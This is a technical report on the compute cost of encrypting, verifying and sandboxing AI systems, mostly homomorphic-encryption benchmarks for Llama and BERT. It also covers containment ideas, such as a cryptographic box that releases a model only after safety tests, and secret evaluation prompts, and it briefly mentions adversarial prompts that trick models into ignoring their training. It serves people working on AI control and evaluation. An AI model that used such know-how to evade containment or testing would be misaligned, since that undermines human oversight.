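# The compute cost of encrypting and sandboxing AI for safety, and what it means for budgets

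## What encryption and isolation are meant to secure, and how their cost is measured

A developer can limit what an AI system, its operator or an outsider is able to do by encrypting the computation, proving cryptographically that it ran as claimed, running it on protected hardware, or confining it to a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts a program off from most files, networks and machines. All of these use extra compute, but the amounts vary enormously. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead of about 1 to 3% for language models on well-configured protected chips, which is within the ordinary variation of a compute bill. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that compute on encrypted text, finds that they take roughly 10,000 times longer to run, so one second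 of work becomes almost three hours.

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Minions* (2025), a paper on dividing work between a user's device and the cloud, describes inference as one pass over the whole prompt, followed by one further pass for every token of the reply. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading compute, treats training as a one-time investment and inference as a running cost, so an overhead on inference recurs with every request.

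### Five methods, and whom they work against

The five methods below come mostly from privacy and cloud-security research, which usually tries to guard against a nosy or dishonest operator. Only the sandbox is meant primarily to guard against the program itself.

| Method | What it hides, proves or blocks | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) | Hides data while a computer calculates on it; the computer never holds the key | The operator, or a thief who copies the machine's memory |
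| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | Hides each party's input from the others during a joint computation | The other parties, rival firms or states included, unless too many of them collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a result came from the stated computation, while private inputs stay secret | An operator that swaps in another model; a developer or rival state that misreports a training run |
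| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Hides code, data and weights inside a running processor; attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, shows which software it loaded | The operator, other customers on the machine, a thief with physical access; with attestation, a state that misreports what its chips are doing |
| Sandbox | Blocks access to files, networks and other machines | The program inside, including the AI itself |

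Encrypting a computation does not prove that it was done correctly. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, list homomorphic encryption as having no verification capability. An operator could run the wrong model on a customer's ciphertext, and the encryption would not reveal it. They rate the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption as very high, that of multi-party computation (MPC) as high, that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high, and that of trusted execution environments (TEEs) as low. TEEs require the user to trust a hardware vendor, while the other three methods rest mainly on mathematical assumptions. Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, accordingly see TEEs as the choice for large-scale use today and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) as a long-term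 endpoint.

Encrypted inference keeps a customer's data private but does not restrict the AI. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a model with 8 billion weights. The customer encrypts a prompt and keeps the key. The server holds the weights in readable form, computes on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted result, which the customer decrypts. This protects the prompt and everything derived from it, but not the weights, which Fan and colleagues treat as public. It also puts no limit on what the model produces, so if the model would have written instructions for a weapon, the customer still receives them.

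Andreoletti and colleagues define privacy to mean that only the client can read the prompt and the reply, so the operator cannot inspect either for misuse. The operator could run a filter under the same encryption, but only the client could decrypt the filter's result.

Containment by encryption uses the same mathematics as private inference, but it hides the AI instead of the user's prompt, and whoever judges the AI holds the key. *FHE can't save us* describes a cryptographic box in which developers encrypt the whole process of training and evaluation, decrypt the model only if it meets safety criteria set in advance, and delete it if it fails. Most of the large matrix multiplications in Fan and colleagues' system pair an encrypted number with an ordinary one, because the model's weights are readable. In a box both numbers would be encrypted, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes extra steps,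 so overheads measured for private prompts are probably too low for a box.

Some safety uses are much closer to what the tools already do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that lets an outside researcher get answers to questions the model's owner has approved, without learning anything else about the owner's systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents TEEs as a way for a regulator or treaty body to confirm claims about how a state or company uses its chips. A developer can also use a TEE to protect its weights from theft, which is close to the technology's original purpose. The published overheads should apply fairly well to these uses.

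### The overhead factor

The overhead factor, k, is the compute a job needs with the protection divided by the compute the same job needs without it. The baseline is plaintext computation, which is ordinary computation on unencrypted data. If k = 1.03, the job needs 3% more compute. For inference, a convenient unit is GPU-seconds per token, the average GPU time needed to generate each output token.

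Researchers rarely report k itself. They report slowdowns, penalties and speed-ups, which convert to k in different ways. A "40% penalty" means k = 1.40 if the job takes 40% longer, but k = 1.67 if output per second falls by 40%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that the total output of one protected model drops by 17.7%. Their raw figures are 1,458.65 tokens per second without protection and 1,239.26 with it, which is a drop of 15.0%. The 17.7% is the difference divided by the protected figure, so it converts directly to k = 1.177. The distinction hardly matters for small overheads, but it can greatly change the result for large ones.

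The protected and unprotected systems being compared may also not be doing the same job. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the encrypted systems they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted. The others had retrained the model, replaced parts of it or left some of the prompt readable, so a ratio between their running time and the original model's partly compares two different tasks. The timing may also leave out early steps. Fan and colleagues exclude the customer's own encryption work, and Asad and Grunseid exclude attestation and the start-up of the protected machine. Both exclusions are reasonable for their purposes, but a service that started a new protected machine for every short task would take noticeably longer than Asad and Grunseid measured.

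### Why one system has several overheads

Even on one machine with one workload, the measured overhead of protection depends on whether the test looks at latency, the time one user waits, or throughput, the machine's total output. Wang and colleagues measured both on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, running the model Mistral-7B at ten requests per second. With protection on, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8%. The gap was 13.2% in the speed of each individual reply and, as already mentioned, 17.7% in total output.

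The measured effect of protection varies even more under other loads. When Wang and colleagues kept 48 requests in progress at once, the median wait for the first token was 23.2% *shorter* with protection than without. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 32 requests in progress, the wait was about seven times as long with protection, at 20.8 seconds against 2.9. The protected machine had already reached its capacity at that load and the unprotected one had not, so requests were queuing on only one of them. At higher loads, with both machines near their limits, the difference shrank to 9.7%. Wang and colleagues warn against planning with a single fixed multiplier.

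A much bigger distortion comes from comparing a lone encrypted request with a lone plaintext request. To produce a token, a GPU must first load the model's weights from memory, and for a single user this loading takes longer than the arithmetic. When many users' requests run as a batch, they share one loading of the weights, so the time per step barely grows with the batch size (*ShuntServe*, 2026). According to *Minions*, arithmetic starts to dominate at a batch size of more than 100 for most models and hardware.

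To see how this affects k, suppose a GPU running a model in plaintext serves 100 users at once, generating 50 tokens per second for each. Running an encrypted version of the model, the same GPU serves one user at a time and takes 20 seconds per token.

| | Plaintext | Encrypted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users served at once | 100 | 1 | |
| Seconds per token, for one user | 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 |
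| Tokens per second, whole GPU | 5,000 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| GPU-seconds per token | 0.0002 | 20 | 100,000 |

The user sees a system that is 1,000 times slower, but the operator needs 100,000 times as many GPUs to serve the same traffic (k = 100,000). The extra factor of 100 is the number of users who were sharing the plaintext machine.

The choice of baseline can change an encrypted system's measured overhead by a factor of hundreds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ways of running one 8-billion-weight model on one H100. Handling one request at a time produced 24.1 tokens per second. A batch of 32 in the same software produced 653.5, and a modern serving program that manages its own batches produced 13,392.5, more than 550 times the single-request rate. Part of that last increase came from better software rather than batching, but either way, comparing an encrypted system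 with the 24.1 figure makes its overhead look much smaller. Real services limit batch size because very large batches slow each user's reply. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed for one user.

Multiplying every published FHE ratio by 100 to account for batching would be a mistake, because the right correction depends on which stage of inference the ratio describes. Batching helps when the model generates text token by token. When the model processes a prompt, the prompt's tokens already share one loading of the weights, so a 128-token prompt behaves rather like a batch of 128. Many FHE benchmarks time only this prompt stage, where a single plaintext request is a much fairer baseline.

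Adding GPUs reduces latency but increases compute. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the encrypted prompt stage of the model Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 25.3 seconds on eight. Latency fell by a factor of 3.7, but compute rose from 94.5 GPU-seconds to 202.4 because the GPUs spent time exchanging data, repeating work or waiting for each other. Reporting only the shorter time would be accurate but would leave out the doubling of k.

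The measured overhead also depends on which hardware is compared. In March 2026 Intel showed Heracles, a chip built for FHE. According to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*, it runs FHE around 5,000 times faster than Intel's best CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Both sides of that comparison are encrypted, so it doesn't show how much slower FHE is than plaintext. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that FHE on a CPU takes a million times as long as plaintext on the same CPU. With a 5,000-fold speed-up, it would still take 200 times as long. But if a GPU does the plaintext job 100 times faster than the CPU, a large model would be served from the GPU, and FHE on Heracles would take 20,000 times as long as that.

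Even among GPUs, the ranking changes with the job. The encrypted workload tested by You and colleagues took 156.7 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre chip, 94.5 on an H100, and 85.3 on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The RTX PRO 6000 is more than three times as fast as the H100 at integer arithmetic, which FHE uses heavily, but has about half the memory bandwidth, which ordinary text generation depends on. When the best hardware for the protected job differs from the best hardware for the plaintext job, GPU-seconds are no longer comparable, and it makes more sense to compare costs in money.

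The cleanest way to measure the overhead a protection adds is to hold the hardware fixed. Asad and Grunseid did this by using the same machine, disks and GPUs with protection switched on or off. Even then, an early run showed a 16% overhead on a workload whose true figure was 2%, because previous jobs had left the GPU in a bad state and nobody had rebooted it. They also found penalties of 30 to 40% with software as shipped, most of which disappeared after they changed settings and applied patches, so overhead measured on an untuned system comes partly from the protection and partly from how the system was set up.

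### Extra compute, lost usefulness and fixed costs

AI safety researchers have a broader term for what a safeguard costs, the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it reliably do what its developers intend) compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. People now apply it to safeguards in general, including containment. *FHE can't save us* uses it mainly for compute, a narrower sense than LessWrong's.

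Encryption and isolation have three costs, which grow in different ways. One is the extra compute that k measures, and it rises with every token or training step that runs under protection.

Lost usefulness covers the tasks a system can no longer do, or can no longer do in time. A programming assistant in a sandbox without internet access cannot look up documentation, and nobody can use a model in a cryptographic box until it is released from it. Neither loss appears on a compute bill. Al Badawi and colleagues report that the better encrypted systems keep high accuracy on their tasks, but latency still makes them impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. An overnight job might tolerate the same delay, although it would use just as many GPU-seconds.

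Fixed costs come from facilities and engineering. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, a forum discussion, preferred a box that developers could build with existing technology. The test hardware would be isolated inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and connected through data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. This setup may be expensive to build, but it costs about the same whether it hosts ten tests or ten thousand. The computers inside run at close to full speed, so k stays near 1.

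Developers can also spend engineering time to reduce the overhead. For one workload on a single GPU, Asad and Grunseid cut it from between 35 and 39% to under 1% by patching the software and changing how it sends work to the chip. This work is done once and saves compute on every later token. The protection makes it harder than usual, because it disables the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools, which could leak information about the protected data. A large operator recovers the investment quickly. A small safety team that wants to run a few protected experiments may do better to leave the software unchanged and accept the higher overhead.

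## Homomorphic encryption of inference

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate encrypted data. Engineers have to rebuild a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, from these three operations, which accounts for most of the extra compute.

Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights, is the usual test case. It has 32 layers with the same structure and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. For a 128-token prompt, a layer receives 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers and outputs the same amount.

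### Packing

According to *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026), existing systems assume that the user's device splits the text into tokens, looks up the list of numbers for each token and encrypts the result. CKKS packs many numbers into the "slots" of one ciphertext. With the usual settings, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, so the layer's input fills 16 ciphertexts.

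A ciphertext is much larger than the numbers it encrypts. It consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and in the settings used in *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a coefficient can be almost 1,446 bits long. A full-size ciphertext therefore takes up about 23.7 MB. It has slots for 32,768 numbers, which would take up 64 KB in ordinary 16-bit form, so encryption multiplies the size of the data by about 360. The factor is higher if some slots are empty. A ciphertext that holds only one token's 4,096 numbers is almost 2,900 times as large as the plaintext.

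Processors cannot handle 1,446-bit integers directly, so the software splits each coefficient into about fifty small remainders and calculates with those. Even adding two ciphertexts, the operation that needs the least computation, takes about 6.7 million small integer additions, or some 200 for every useful number.

### Multiplying and rotating

Multiplication costs more than addition, and how much more depends on whether both numbers are encrypted. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is random and

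b = −a·s + m + e.

Here s is the secret key, m is the packed message and e is a small random error that makes the encryption secure. Whoever knows s can compute a·s + b and get m + e, which is close enough to m. (All of this happens modulo a large number Q.)

To multiply the message by a readable weight w, the server multiplies both halves by w. This takes two polynomial products. If both factors are encrypted, the server needs a ciphertext that decrypts to the product of the two messages:

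(a₁s + b₁)(a₂s + b₂) = a₁a₂s² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + b₁b₂.

That takes four polynomial products and leaves a term in s², which the ordinary decryption formula cannot handle. The server removes this term by key switching, which extends the polynomials to a larger modulus, multiplies them by a special public key and converts them back. Jayashankar and colleagues put the size of the keys for this at 10 to 50 GB for a typical machine-learning workload.

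Rotation shifts every number in a ciphertext by the same number of slots, and it also needs a key switch. Programs under CKKS need rotation because they can't pick out a slot the way an ordinary program reads an entry of a list. To add up four encrypted numbers (a, b, c, d), the server rotates the ciphertext by two places and adds it to the original, which gives (a+c, b+d, a+c, b+d). It then rotates that result by one place and adds again, so every slot contains a+b+c+d.

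A matrix multiplication consists of thousands of such sums. The simplest method needs about one rotation for each row of the matrix. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard trick that splits the rotations into small and large steps, so their number grows with the square root of the matrix size. For 128 rows, 16 small and 8 large steps replace 128 separate rotations. The server can also reuse rotated copies. In You and colleagues' example BERT program, the server turns four input ciphertexts into 64 rotated ones and uses all 64 in each of the three matrix products at the start of the attention step.

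The readable weights grow too, because the server has to arrange them in the same slots and encode them as polynomials. Many systems also store several shifted or repeated copies to speed up multiplication. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B's weights would take 112 TB in this form, about 7,000 times the 16 GB they take at two bytes each. They found that the repetition leaves a regular pattern in the encoded polynomials, so they could store only the distinct values and cut the total to 982 GB without loss. That is still far more than a single GPU can hold, so their program keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and copies each layer's share to the GPUs just before it is needed.

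### Softmax and other nonlinear functions

Between the matrix products, a transformer applies functions that addition and multiplication cannot compute exactly. One is softmax, which the attention step uses to turn a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. CKKS supports neither exponentials nor division, so developers approximate both with polynomials or repeated multiplication.

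Lim and colleagues give a common method for approximating exponentials and division. The server approximates the exponential of x as (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, with k equal to 7 or 8, by squaring 1 + x/2ᵏ seven or eight times. To divide by a, it starts with a guess y for 1/a and repeatedly replaces y with y(2 − ay). Each round improves the guess and requires two more multiplications in a row.

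Each successive multiplication uses up a "level" of the ciphertext. CKKS stores a number as a large integer multiplied by a scaling factor. After a multiplication the factor appears twice, so the server divides it out once, which shrinks the modulus Q. When Q is too small to shrink again, the ciphertext has no levels left and cannot be multiplied again. Evaluating a polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, and the number of multiplications between ciphertexts grows roughly with √d.

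Inputs that cover a wide range require high-degree polynomials, and language models produce a few extremely large values. Park and colleagues measured inputs of up to 2,244 to Llama's normalisation step, which rescales the numbers between the other operations. They put a few fixed, public tokens before the prompt to absorb most of these large values, and the largest input fell to 7.65. They also multiplied the model's internal numbers by a rotation matrix, which spreads out the remaining large values without changing the model's output. With the narrower ranges, the main part of their softmax takes 8 levels instead of 13.

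None of this has to reduce accuracy. In a plaintext simulation, Park and colleagues found that 12 bits of precision left Llama's predictions as good as before. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted BERT model scored 69.3% on a test of textual reasoning, the same as the plaintext version. Other groups accept a small loss of accuracy in return for speed. In *ELLMo*, Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026) simplified softmax and normalisation in a very small BERT model, which removed up to 46% of the refresh operations described below and lowered accuracy by between 0 and 1.5%.

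### Bootstrapping

A ciphertext that has run out of levels needs bootstrapping, which restores a large Q while the data stays encrypted. The server first reinterprets the ciphertext under a larger modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old, small modulus to each number. It then removes these multiples with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave. A sine wave repeats at regular intervals, so it gives the same value whichever multiple was added.

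Bootstrapping itself consists of multiplications and rotations, so it uses up many of the levels it restores. *Cachemir* (2026), another encrypted Llama system, provides 13 levels for useful work and reserves 15, more than half of the levels in a fresh ciphertext, for bootstrapping. Developers cannot avoid this by choosing a larger Q, because at a fixed polynomial size a larger Q makes the encryption easier to break.

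Jayashankar and colleagues report that a bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on one H100. Their Llama-3-8B run on a 128-token prompt takes 370 seconds and needs 5,890 bootstraps. If each bootstrap takes as long during the run as it does in isolation, they take 115 seconds altogether, or 31% of the total. The same calculation gives 54% for BERT-Base, a much smaller model.

Researchers disagree about the main bottleneck. Lim and colleagues say it is frequently bootstrapping, *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) identifies the polynomial approximations, and Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, identify matrix multiplication. They may all be right about their own systems. In *MOAI* (2026), the three matrix products in the feed-forward step of a single Llama-3-8B layer take 18.15 seconds of GPU time, while each bootstrap takes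 only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. In Park and colleagues' test, which uses a much longer prompt, attention takes more than half of each layer's time. Halving the time spent on bootstrapping will therefore not halve the bill, and on large models the saving may be closer to a sixth.

### Readable and encrypted weights

Jayashankar, Park and their colleagues leave the weights unencrypted, as Fan and colleagues do, which saves a great deal of computation. Going by the matrix sizes, more than 99% of the multiplications in a Llama layer with a 128-token prompt involve a weight. The rest are in the attention step, where the model multiplies encrypted numbers derived from one token by encrypted numbers derived from another.

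If the weights are encrypted as well, that 99% moves to the slower kind of multiplication, which takes four polynomial products instead of two and also requires key switches. The server can reduce the number of key switches by adding up many products first and switching once, a technique that Lim and colleagues call lazy relinearisation. But the compression that brought Llama's weights down to 982 GB would no longer work, because it relies on repeated values and encrypted polynomials look random. Packed as tightly as possible, 8 billion encrypted weights would fill about 244,000 ciphertexts. These would take up 5.8 TB at full size, although the server could store them at a smaller modulus if it used them only for shallow calculations.

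Park and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of how far running time can diverge from the amount of arithmetic. On eight GPUs, the attention part of a Llama-2-7B layer took 1.5 seconds and the feed-forward part 0.56, although attention involves only about a quarter as many multiplications. The comparison between encrypted and readable factors is imprecise because the attention time includes softmax and most of the earlier tokens in this test were public. The Llama timings in the rest of this section all come from systems with readable weights or, in one commercial case, a public model, so they are a lower bound for a cryptographic box.

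In ordinary CKKS, a server can multiply two ciphertexts only if they are encrypted under the same secret key. A customer who can decrypt the reply could therefore also decrypt the encrypted weights if they obtained them. This is not a problem for a developer that encrypts its own model and test prompts. Two parties who distrust each other would need to split the key between them, which is a form of multi-party computation.

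### Measured times

BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, classifies text and does not write replies. In 2025, Moon et al.'s system THOR used it to process 128 encrypted tokens in 602 seconds on one A100. Lim et al. also list Powerformer at 344 seconds, though it requires retraining the model with simpler functions, and Tricycle, which came after THOR, at 100.55 seconds. Jayashankar et al. reached 66.1 seconds on one A100. You et al. then ran THOR's own algorithm through their automatic planner and took 24.6 seconds on the same type of card, a 24-fold speedup over THOR's published time from software alone.

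Results for Llama have improved almost as quickly. Jayashankar and colleagues' preprint from late 2025 reported 295 seconds for a 128-token prompt on eight H100s. The version they published in September 2026 reports 62 seconds on the same hardware and 43 seconds on eight B200s, NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs. The outdated 295-second figure is still widely quoted.

| Work | GPUs | Encrypted tokens | Time to first token | Time per later token |
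|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025 preprint | 8 H100 | 128 | 295 s | not measured |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026 | 8 H100 | 128 | 62 s | not measured |
| You and colleagues | 8 H100 | 128 | 25.3 s | not measured |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 paper | 8 RTX 4090 | last 128 of 4,096 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, FHE.org slides | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 | 15 s | 1 s |
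| De Poorter (company claim) | 8 B200 | not stated | under 5 s | about 0.5 s |

The rows are not fully comparable. In the January paper, Park and colleagues assume that only the end of the prompt is sensitive, so the server processes the first 3,968 tokens in plaintext and the last 128 under encryption. This is harder than processing a 128-token encrypted prompt, because each encrypted token still has to attend to all the public ones, but much easier than encrypting all 4,096 tokens. It would not count as fully private under the strict standard of Al Badawi and colleagues, which requires the whole prompt to be encrypted. Park and colleagues also timed a single layer and multiplied by 32, whereas Jayashankar and colleagues ran the whole model.

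Later in 2026, Park and colleagues presented slides with the same title to FHE.org, a community of FHE researchers. They reported 15 seconds for the prompt and one second per output token on eight RTX 5090s, NVIDIA's top consumer cards. They seem more likely to have run Llama-2-7B, which the title names, than Llama-3-8B. A slide on the architecture is labelled Llama-3-8B, but it lists a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is the size of Llama-2's, while Llama-3's has 128,256. The difference matters little for speed, because the January paper timed both models and the results were within about 3% of each other. The slides again describe a public part of the prompt followed by 128 encrypted tokens, but do not give the length of the public part in the timed run.

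Generation became 33 times faster between the paper and the slides, and most of that speedup cannot come from the new cards. According to the specifications in You et al., an RTX 5090 has 2.5 times the integer speed of an RTX 4090, 1.8 times the memory bandwidth and, in these servers, four times the communication speed between cards. The remaining factor of eight or more must come from better algorithms or a shorter public prompt. The one-second figure deserves some caution until the group publishes a full description.

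The fastest claimed speed comes from Belfort, a company that sells encrypted computing. On 30 November 2026 it opened a research preview called Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that replies start within five seconds and continue at about two tokens per second. The announcement calls this more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but it is only twice the speed reported in Park and colleagues' slides. Belfort advises using the preview only with test data.

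Writing a reply entirely under encryption is harder than these figures suggest. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, looks up the list of numbers that represents it and feeds those numbers back in. Park and colleagues' paper leaves out the choice of token. The user's device can make that choice, but it then has to stay online and exchange messages with the server for every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) keeps the whole loop on the server. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with around a sixtieth of Llama-3-8B's weights, each generated token required 1,072 bootstraps and took 544 seconds on H100s, compared with 4,715 seconds for an unoptimised version.

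Choosing tokens under encryption accounts for some of the 544 seconds per token, but the software probably accounts for more. The total works out to half a second per bootstrap, including all the work in between. Jayashankar and colleagues can do a bootstrap in a twenty-fifth of that time. The two groups' settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good implementation could run the full loop far faster.

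### The overhead factor for Llama

Jayashankar and colleagues report a plaintext time for the prompt stage on the same type of GPU, which most FHE papers do not do. The table below divides the encrypted times on one H100 by their plaintext time. ResNet-20 is a small network that classifies images.

| Model | Encrypted, Jayashankar and colleagues | Encrypted, You and colleagues | Plaintext | Ratio |
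|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, one image | 0.62 s | | 0.003 s | 210 |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 36.1 s | 15.0 s | 0.007 s | 5,200 and 2,100 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 370 s | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | 12,300 and 3,200 |

The ratio of 3,200 for Llama is the best sourced result for a whole prompt on one GPU, but it probably understates the slowdown from encryption. The plaintext GPU processed 128 tokens in 0.03 seconds, or about 4,300 tokens per second. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, discussed above, one H100 running a modern serving program generated 13,392.5 tokens per second. Processing a prompt should be at least as fast as generating text, so the plaintext GPU in the comparison was far from fully used. Against the higher rate, the 94.5 seconds reported by You and colleagues correspond to k ≈ 9,900. A fair figure for the prompt stage is therefore between 3,000 and 10,000.

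Generation has a higher overhead. Park and colleagues' slides imply 8 GPU-seconds per output token (eight GPUs for one second), and Belfort's claim implies 4. The table shows these figures multiplied by the three plaintext rates from *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

| Plaintext baseline on one H100 | Tokens per second | k, Belfort | k, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 24.1 | 96 | 190 |
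| Batch of 32, same software | 653.5 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| Modern serving program | 13,392.5 | 54,000 | 107,000 |

The bottom row, which is the relevant one for a developer's budget, assumes that all eight GPUs work only on a single encrypted reply. It uses a different plaintext model of similar size for comparison, and leaves out the prompt stage and the user's own encryption work. It also counts every GPU as one H100, although a B200 was about 1.5 times as fast as an H100 in Jayashankar and colleagues' plaintext test, and an RTX 5090 has roughly half an H100's memory bandwidth. Adjusting for these differences would raise Belfort's k to about 80,000 and lower Park and colleagues' k to somewhere near 57,000. If the two timings are accurate, k is probably between 50,000 and 100,000 for generated text.

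The overhead is higher for generation because computation can't readily be shared across users or tokens. In plaintext, a GPU loads the weights once to serve many users. Lim and colleagues point out that under CKKS, different users cannot share a ciphertext unless they also share a key. One new token also fills only an eighth of the slots in a standard ciphertext, while a bootstrap takes about the same amount of computation however many slots are in use. In Park and colleagues' slides, a prompt token takes 0.94 GPU-seconds and a generated token takes 8. Jayashankar and colleagues mention batching encrypted requests as future work and expect memory to limit it.

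These results largely agree with Al Badawi and colleagues, who surveyed 20 CKKS-based systems and put the gap in running time at about four orders of magnitude. They also help explain why quoted ranges vary so much. News coverage of FHE chips, such as *La puce Heracles d'Intel traite des données entièrement chiffrées sans les déchiffrer*, tends to give thousands to tens of thousands, which is reasonable for prompts. Another common range, 100 to 10,000, is too low for budgeting a language model, though its lower end fits small image networks or a comparison with a badly used plaintext GPU. A range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is safer but includes now-obsolete systems. Jayashankar and colleagues scale up the results of NEXUS, an earlier system, to 13,271 seconds for a 128-token Llama prompt on four A100s, which would make k about 1.3 million. Only the most recent systems have brought k below 10,000.

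### Chips built for FHE

Intel developed Heracles under DPRIVE, a five-year programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop hardware for computing on encrypted data. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* gives Intel's own figures, which put Heracles at 1,074 to 5,547 times the speed of a 24-core Xeon on seven basic fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) operations.

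The baseline is again a CPU running FHE rather than a GPU running plaintext. Jayashankar and colleagues list plaintext times for their Llama prompt of 1.5 seconds on a CPU and 0.03 seconds on an H100, a factor of 50. A developer budgeting for GPUs therefore has to multiply any overhead calculated against a plaintext CPU by about 50.

Heracles also has not been shown running a language model. In Intel's live demonstration, a voter queried an encrypted database to check that the state had recorded her ballot correctly. Root.cz's *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty* gives 15 milliseconds for the Xeon and 14 microseconds for Heracles, a speedup of about 1,070 times, which is at the bottom of Intel's range. The chip has 48 GB of fast memory, about a twentieth of what Llama-3-8B's weights need even in compressed form, so a system built around it would have to constantly load weights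 from outside the chip.

For a developer, the more useful comparison is between such chips and GPUs that run FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with several chip designs from the research literature. The GPUs roughly matched CraterLake, an early design, and were 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon-8, a later one that combines eight chips. The chip times came from simulations, and Jayashankar and colleagues say that these designs cannot run Llama-3-8B because they cannot load data from a host computer during the calculation. If a future chip solved this problem and kept a fourfold speed advantage over the GPUs, k for generated text would still be above 10,000.

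Belfort has a more ambitious plan to build dedicated hardware that would, by 2029, make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. In-house GPUs often sit idle, so this is an easier target than matching the cost of plaintext inference in the cloud. It would still require an enormous improvement on two tokens per second from eight B200s.

### Confidential test prompts

Most of these measurements concern customer privacy, but they apply almost directly to one safety use. An outside evaluator may want to test a developer's model with questions the developer never sees, so that the developer cannot train on them. As in the privacy case, the server holds readable weights and the prompt is encrypted.

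Short tests take a modest amount of compute to run under homomorphic encryption. At You et al.'s 94.5 seconds per prompt, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens, each answered with one token, would use about 26 H100-hours on an 8-billion-weight model. The plaintext run takes about 30 seconds, so the total stays small even with an overhead in the thousands. A model 50 times as large would need some 1,300 H100-hours if compute grew in proportion to the number of weights. That assumption is optimistic, since nobody has published a full encrypted run on a model much larger than 8 billion weights.

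An evaluator also has an advantage over a commercial service, because it can encrypt all its questions under one key and let them share ciphertexts. It is unclear how much this helps with prompts, which already fill their slots. Shokri and Tsoutsos pack 256 inputs to BERT-Base together and need 7.04 seconds per input on one RTX 5090, while You and colleagues need 17.8 seconds for a single input on the same card. On an A100, however, the packed version is slower, at 29.98 seconds per input against 24.6. Sharing should help more with generated text, where most slots are empty.

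Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. At Belfort's claimed rate, a 10,000-token answer would take almost an hour and a half and use 11 GPU-hours. The actual figures would be higher, because generation slows down as the encrypted text grows longer. Testing an AI agent under homomorphic encryption is not feasible for now, because each task involves many such answers.

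Accuracy is also a problem, particularly for safety testing. Developers fit the polynomials to the range of values that ordinary text produces. Outside that range a polynomial's output can become enormous, so Park and colleagues chose cautious limits. Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to adversarial and unusual inputs as an open problem, but safety evaluators use such inputs all the time, including prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its training. If the encrypted model gave a strange answer to one of these prompts, the evaluator could not tell whether the model or the approximation was responsible without rerunning the prompt in plaintext, which would reveal it to the developer.

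## Splitting a computation among several parties

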